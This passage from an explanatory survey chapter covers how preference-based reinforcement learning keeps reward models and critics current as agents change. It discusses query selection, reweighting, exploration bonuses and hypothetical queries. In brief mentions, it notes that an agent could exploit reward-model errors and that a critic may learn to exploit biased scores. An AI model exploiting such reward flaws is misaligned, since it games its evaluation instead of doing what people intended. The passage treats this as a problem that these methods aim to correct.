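The reward models stay fixed between rounds of questions, while the agent keeps changing. Suppose a round comes every 10,000 steps, and the agent discovers a hospital just after a round. If it spends 40% of its time there, it takes 4,000 steps in the hospital before the next round, all evaluated by reward models that haven't been trained on any judgements about hospitals.

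The next round may not help either. If the agent has a million stored steps, only 0.4% of them show the hospital, and there is a 67% chance that 100 clips drawn at random will include none of it. Drawing the clips from the latest 10,000 steps instead would give about 40 that show the hospital.

In *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Heo, Kim and colleagues (2026) attribute the weak results of many earlier methods to queries about outdated experience that the current policy is unlikely to repeat. Their method favours clips that resemble the agent's current behaviour. They warn that this alone makes the guidance too local, because the reward model overfits to early feedback and starts to overestimate. They therefore also reset the reward model, and the value estimates that depend on it, at selected points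 in training.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that choosing questions to improve the reward model overall doesn't necessarily improve the agent's performance. For example, more accurate scores for a warehouse don't help an agent that has moved on to the hospital.

People also take time to answer. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with this by collecting many pairs of trajectories first and then asking about the most informative ones, so training doesn't stop at every step to wait for a label. Meanwhile, the agent acts on the old reward. Eventually the money for labels runs out. When Liang and colleagues tested smaller budgets, they stopped asking questions partway through training, so the agent learned from a frozen evaluator for the rest of the run.

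Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested reward models trained on a fixed set of comparisons. The models scored trajectories similar to those in the set reliably, but scored new ones that the policy reached by exploring less reliably. Errors on trajectories close to the current policy were especially damaging because they misdirected its next updates.

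Their method, Proximal Policy Exploration, has two components. The first sends the agent to states that are near its current behaviour but rare in the comparison data. The second picks questions from a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar trajectories, so that the reward model learns about the new ones without losing accuracy on the old. The HalfCheetah experiments suggest that this mixture matters, because reward models trained mostly on clips of skilled running gave poor guidance to an agent that was just starting to learn. In simulated control tasks, the method made better use of both feedback and practice than earlier methods. *Optimizing Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, also reports that more varied feedback made human effort considerably more productive.

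### Critics that go stale

The same lag affects language-model agents. *No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies *critics*, which are models that read an agent's attempt at a task and write advice for the next one. These critics give practical help and don't judge ethics, but they can fall behind the agent in the same way as an evaluator.

They collected failed attempts from early, middle and late in training, had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe the cause of each failure, and mapped the descriptions by meaning. In all four test environments, the most common causes changed as training made failures rarer.

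In the ECHO method, the critic writes eight pieces of advice on an attempt, and the agent tries again with each one. The critic's reward depends on how much the agent's score improves, so the critic trains alongside the agent. The table gives scores for a 4-billion-parameter agent trained with no critic, a frozen critic and a critic that kept learning.

| Environment | No critic | Frozen critic | Learning critic |
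|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 82.4 | 83.6 | 90.0 |
| Household tasks | 87.5 | 85.8 | 91.3 |
| Science experiments | 79.1 | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| Searching for answers | 33.3 | 40.3 | 47.3 |

In two of the environments, using the frozen critic gave worse results than using no critic. With a 7-billion-parameter agent, this happened only in the science experiments (72.2 with the frozen critic, 81.2 without a critic).

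Staleness may not explain the whole difference. The frozen critic appears to have been an ordinary language model with no training as a critic. If so, it was less skilled from the start as well as increasingly out of date. The shopping results fit staleness better, since the agent with the frozen critic did well early on and fell behind later.

ECHO can update its critic easily because the environment scores every new attempt. Li and colleagues caution that if those scores are biased, the critic may learn to exploit the bias. An ethical evaluator has no automatic score to learn from, so each update needs new human judgements.

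### Reweighting old judgements

If new judgements are expensive, designers can try to get more out of the old ones, as Ackermann and colleagues did by reweighting them toward the current model's answers. Let $\pi_1$ be the language model that wrote the original answers and $\pi$ the current one. For a comparison between a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, the weight is

$$w = \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)\,\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_1(y^+ \mid x)\,\pi_1(y^- \mid x)}$$

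If the current model is four times as likely as the original to give each of the two answers in a comparison, that comparison counts 16 times. With enough data, training on the weighted comparisons gives the same result as training on new comparisons of the current model's own answers.

The number of comparisons needed can be large, because the paper's bound on the error grows in proportion to the largest weight and typically shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons. Raising the largest weight from 1 to 16 therefore takes about 256 times as much data to offset, which is why the team flattened the weights so heavily in practice. In a run where GPT-4.1 nano both supplied the preferences and judged the results, summaries beat the reference summaries 70% of the time, against 57% with standard training. Part of that gain may again come from moving the reference point of the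 KL penalty.

Reweighting cannot replace missing judgements. The method requires that $\pi_1$ could have produced every answer that $\pi$ might give. Language models meet this requirement in theory, because they assign some probability to every possible text. But an answer that $\pi_1$ gives once in a billion attempts will almost certainly be missing from a set of 100,000 comparisons, which leaves no judgement of it to reweight. Similarly, a robot's evaluator may have been trained without any clips from hospitals. Reweighting could give more weight to the kitchen clips that look most like hospitals, but someone still has to judge a hospital scene.

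### Exploring toward disagreement

Liang and colleagues went a step further and paid the agent to find states that need judging. Their method, RUNE, rewards the agent with

$$\bar r(s,a) + \beta_t\,u(s,a), \qquad \beta_t = \beta_0(1-\rho)^t$$

where $\bar r$ is the average of three reward models and $u$ is the standard deviation of their scores. A pessimistic agent subtracts the same quantity. In the earlier example of an unfamiliar action with an average score of 0.70, pessimism lowered the score to 0.35, while RUNE's initial weight of $\beta_0 = 0.05$ would raise it to 0.72.

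The bonus is small because the reward models' outputs lie between −1 and 1. At a decay rate $\rho$ of 0.0001, it halves about every 7,000 training steps. It should also shrink in any state that the teacher has judged often, as the reward models come to agree.

The team tested RUNE on seven robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer, with two limits on the number of questions for each task. Adding the bonus raised the average success rate in 12 of the 14 comparisons, and the other two were ties at 100%. RUNE also did better than bonuses for novel states. However, each average comes from only five runs, so the evidence is weaker than the 12 improvements suggest. With 500 questions, success at closing a door rose from 80% to 100%, but the spread around the 80% average matches four perfect runs and one complete failure. Liang and colleagues also tuned the decay rate and reported the best results.

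The finding most relevant to an evaluator is that exploring states where the reward models disagreed made those models more accurate. On states reached by random actions, the reward models trained with RUNE were closer to the true reward than those trained without it.

The agent gets no bonus for visiting states where all three models make the same error, so this method misses those errors, as pessimism does.

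Whether the agent should seek or avoid disputed states depends mostly on whether someone will judge them and how much harm visiting them could do. Visiting a disputed state is useful in a simulator with a teacher available, but it is only a risk in a real ward or after the labelling budget has run out. The choice is hardest in a real environment where people are willing to answer but the agent could do damage before they're asked.

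Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, use both attitudes at different stages. Their agent learns from recordings and never explores for itself. To choose a question, the system trains several value estimates $V_i$ and looks for the two recorded trajectories that maximise

$$\Big|\big(V_i(\tau_1) - V_j(\tau_1)\big) - \big(V_i(\tau_2) - V_j(\tau_2)\big)\Big|$$

Suppose one estimate values the trajectories at 5 and 1, and another values them at 2 and 4. The expression equals 6. The two estimates rank the trajectories in opposite orders, so a person's answer will be evidence against one of them. If the second estimate were instead 3 points lower than the first on both trajectories, the expression would be zero, and the answer wouldn't help to choose between the estimates.

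OPRIDE needed only ten questions for some of the robot-arm tasks. To be cautious when training the policy, it lowers the discount factor where its value estimates disagree most. At a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 50 steps away keeps 61% of its value, while at 0.9 it keeps 0.5%, so uncertain later rewards hardly count. A designer shouldn't copy this step for ethical costs without changing it, because rewards in OPRIDE's theory are never negative. If the numbers stood for harm, a lower discount factor would make the agent give less weight to later harm where it should be most careful.

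*SENIOR* (2025) instead uses a bonus that depends on how common a state is in the preference data divided by how common it is in the agent's recent experience. A state that makes up 10% of the preference data and 1% of recent experience gets a ratio of 10, while a hospital that never appears in the preference data gets a ratio near zero. This steers the agent toward states that people have already judged but it has rarely visited recently, which is safer than seeking disagreement but does little to extend the evaluator's data.

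### When the first visit does the harm

All these methods share a serious weakness, which is that a person can compare two clips only after the agent has produced them. If one shows a robot giving a patient the wrong drug, the judgement may protect later patients but not the one in the clip. If an evaluator misjudges 20 unrelated kinds of irreversible harm, and exploration eventually leads to all of them, each kind will have harmed someone before a person's judgement can correct the evaluator. A bonus for disagreement would lead the agent to these harms sooner.

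Handing the action to a supervisor avoids this if the agent asks in time. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) instead proposes asking a person about imagined behaviour before the agent acts.

Their method, ReQueST, begins by training a *world model*, which predicts what each action would lead to. The system then composes a trajectory $\tau$ that maximises

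$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where $p(\tau)$ is how plausible the world model finds the trajectory, $J$ is how useful a judgement on it would be, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The system uses four versions of $J$ in turn. They favour trajectories on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees, trajectories with high predicted reward (to expose overrated conduct), trajectories with low predicted reward (to collect examples of danger), and trajectories unlike any that the person has already judged. The person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the reward models retrain. Only then does an agent act on the learned reward.

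Reddy and colleagues illustrate the idea with the trolley problem, in which a driver can divert a train from one group of people toward another. Suppose that in ordinary operation, either one track is empty or the current track has fewer people on it. A driver who wants to minimise deaths and a driver who refuses to steer into anyone would then always do the same thing, so no amount of ordinary data could tell them apart. Asking what each would do in an imagined case with five people ahead and one on the side track would show the difference without hurting anyone.

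In the main safety experiment, an agent had to reach a goal on a flat map while avoiding a trap. It started in the corner far from the trap during training and in the corner near the trap during the test. Two comparison methods collected judgements only on behaviour in the training environment. Their reward models detected no unsafe states, and their agents fell into the trap 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model detected every unsafe state, and its agent never fell in.

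The questions also revealed an error that an agent could have exploited. The first demonstrations led up and to the right toward the goal, so the reward model predicted high rewards for continuing past it. The system generated hypothetical trajectories that went past the goal, and the simulated user labelled them neutral, which corrected the reward model before any agent acted on the error.

When the agent started from the same place in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the other methods, and sometimes worse. Real behaviour is the better source of questions when the agent won't reach unfamiliar states.

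### The world model has to know about the danger

Imagined trajectories are only as good as the model that produces them, and the experiments made a good model easier to obtain. On the map, the researchers wrote the rules of movement by hand. The system could also ask for judgements on jumps from the starting point to any position, including the trap. The researchers describe this task as a sanity check, which they expected the system to pass using such impossible jumps. In a second test, a classifier had to recognise handwritten digits from 0 to 4 after training in an environment that contained only 5 to 9, but the model that generated the imagined images had been trained on all ten digits.

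The third test, a car-racing game, did use learned dynamics. ReQueST again beat the comparison methods, mainly by collecting judgements on more varied and more dangerous driving. But the car started from the same kinds of state in training and testing, and the system worked best when it kept to trajectories that were plausible under the world model. So none of the three tests shows a learned world model correctly simulating a kind of danger that was missing from its training data.

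Collecting the data to train a world model can also be dangerous. Reddy and colleagues trained theirs on random behaviour, which may include visits to unsafe states. They note that one world model can be reused for many later tasks, so the data need not be collected again for each one, and that designers could instead use safe demonstrations and records of past failures. A model trained only on safe demonstrations would still have to extrapolate to predict the results of dangerous actions.

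Errors also build up over a long trajectory. If a world model gets each step right 99% of the time, independently, it gets all of a 50-step trajectory right only 61% of the time. Suppose the model predicts that a food cart will topple into an empty street. Someone who watches that prediction may reasonably call it harmless, but if the real street is full of people, the evaluator has learned from a judgement that doesn't apply to the real event.

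### Can people judge strange situations?

Every method in this section assumes that people know the right answer when asked. The experiments hardly test this assumption, because programs gave most of the answers. Liang and colleagues used a script that read the true reward, Reddy and colleagues used simulated users who did the same, and Ackermann and colleagues mostly used a larger reward model.

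People may not be able to judge these states reliably. The crowdworkers who checked the Infocom annotations often disagreed about which acts were good or bad. In the car-racing game, Reddy and colleagues found that trajectories composed with too much freedom became incomprehensible, so the most informative questions may be the hardest to answer. They also doubt that people can meaningfully judge very long and complex behaviour, such as a sequence of drug treatments. They suggest having AI systems help with the evaluation, but the behaviour could also be unlike anything in those systems' training data.

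Asking more people helps only if each is more likely to be right than wrong. If each person has a 60% chance of judging a case correctly, independently of the others, a majority of 25 is right about 85% of the time. If a strange scene misleads people so that each has only a 40% chance, the majority is right about 15% of the time. The evaluator would then learn the wrong answer, and the large majority behind that answer would make it look reliable.

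People can't judge every case. In the standard setup that Liang and colleagues describe, a teacher can call two clips incomparable, and the system discards the question. Their scripted teacher didn't need this option, but with real people, discarding the question could leave the reward models with no data about the state. The models would then go on disagreeing, and the bonus would keep sending the agent back to a state that people can't judge. A designer could instead record "can't judge" as an answer, keep the agent away from such states, and show the person more of the scene before asking again.

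Reddy and colleagues see one benefit in having people look at the questions, which is that a person can tell whether a case that divides the reward models is a real dilemma or is hard only for the models. A few labels will settle the easy cases, but for a dilemma, someone has to decide what the agent should do while people disagree.
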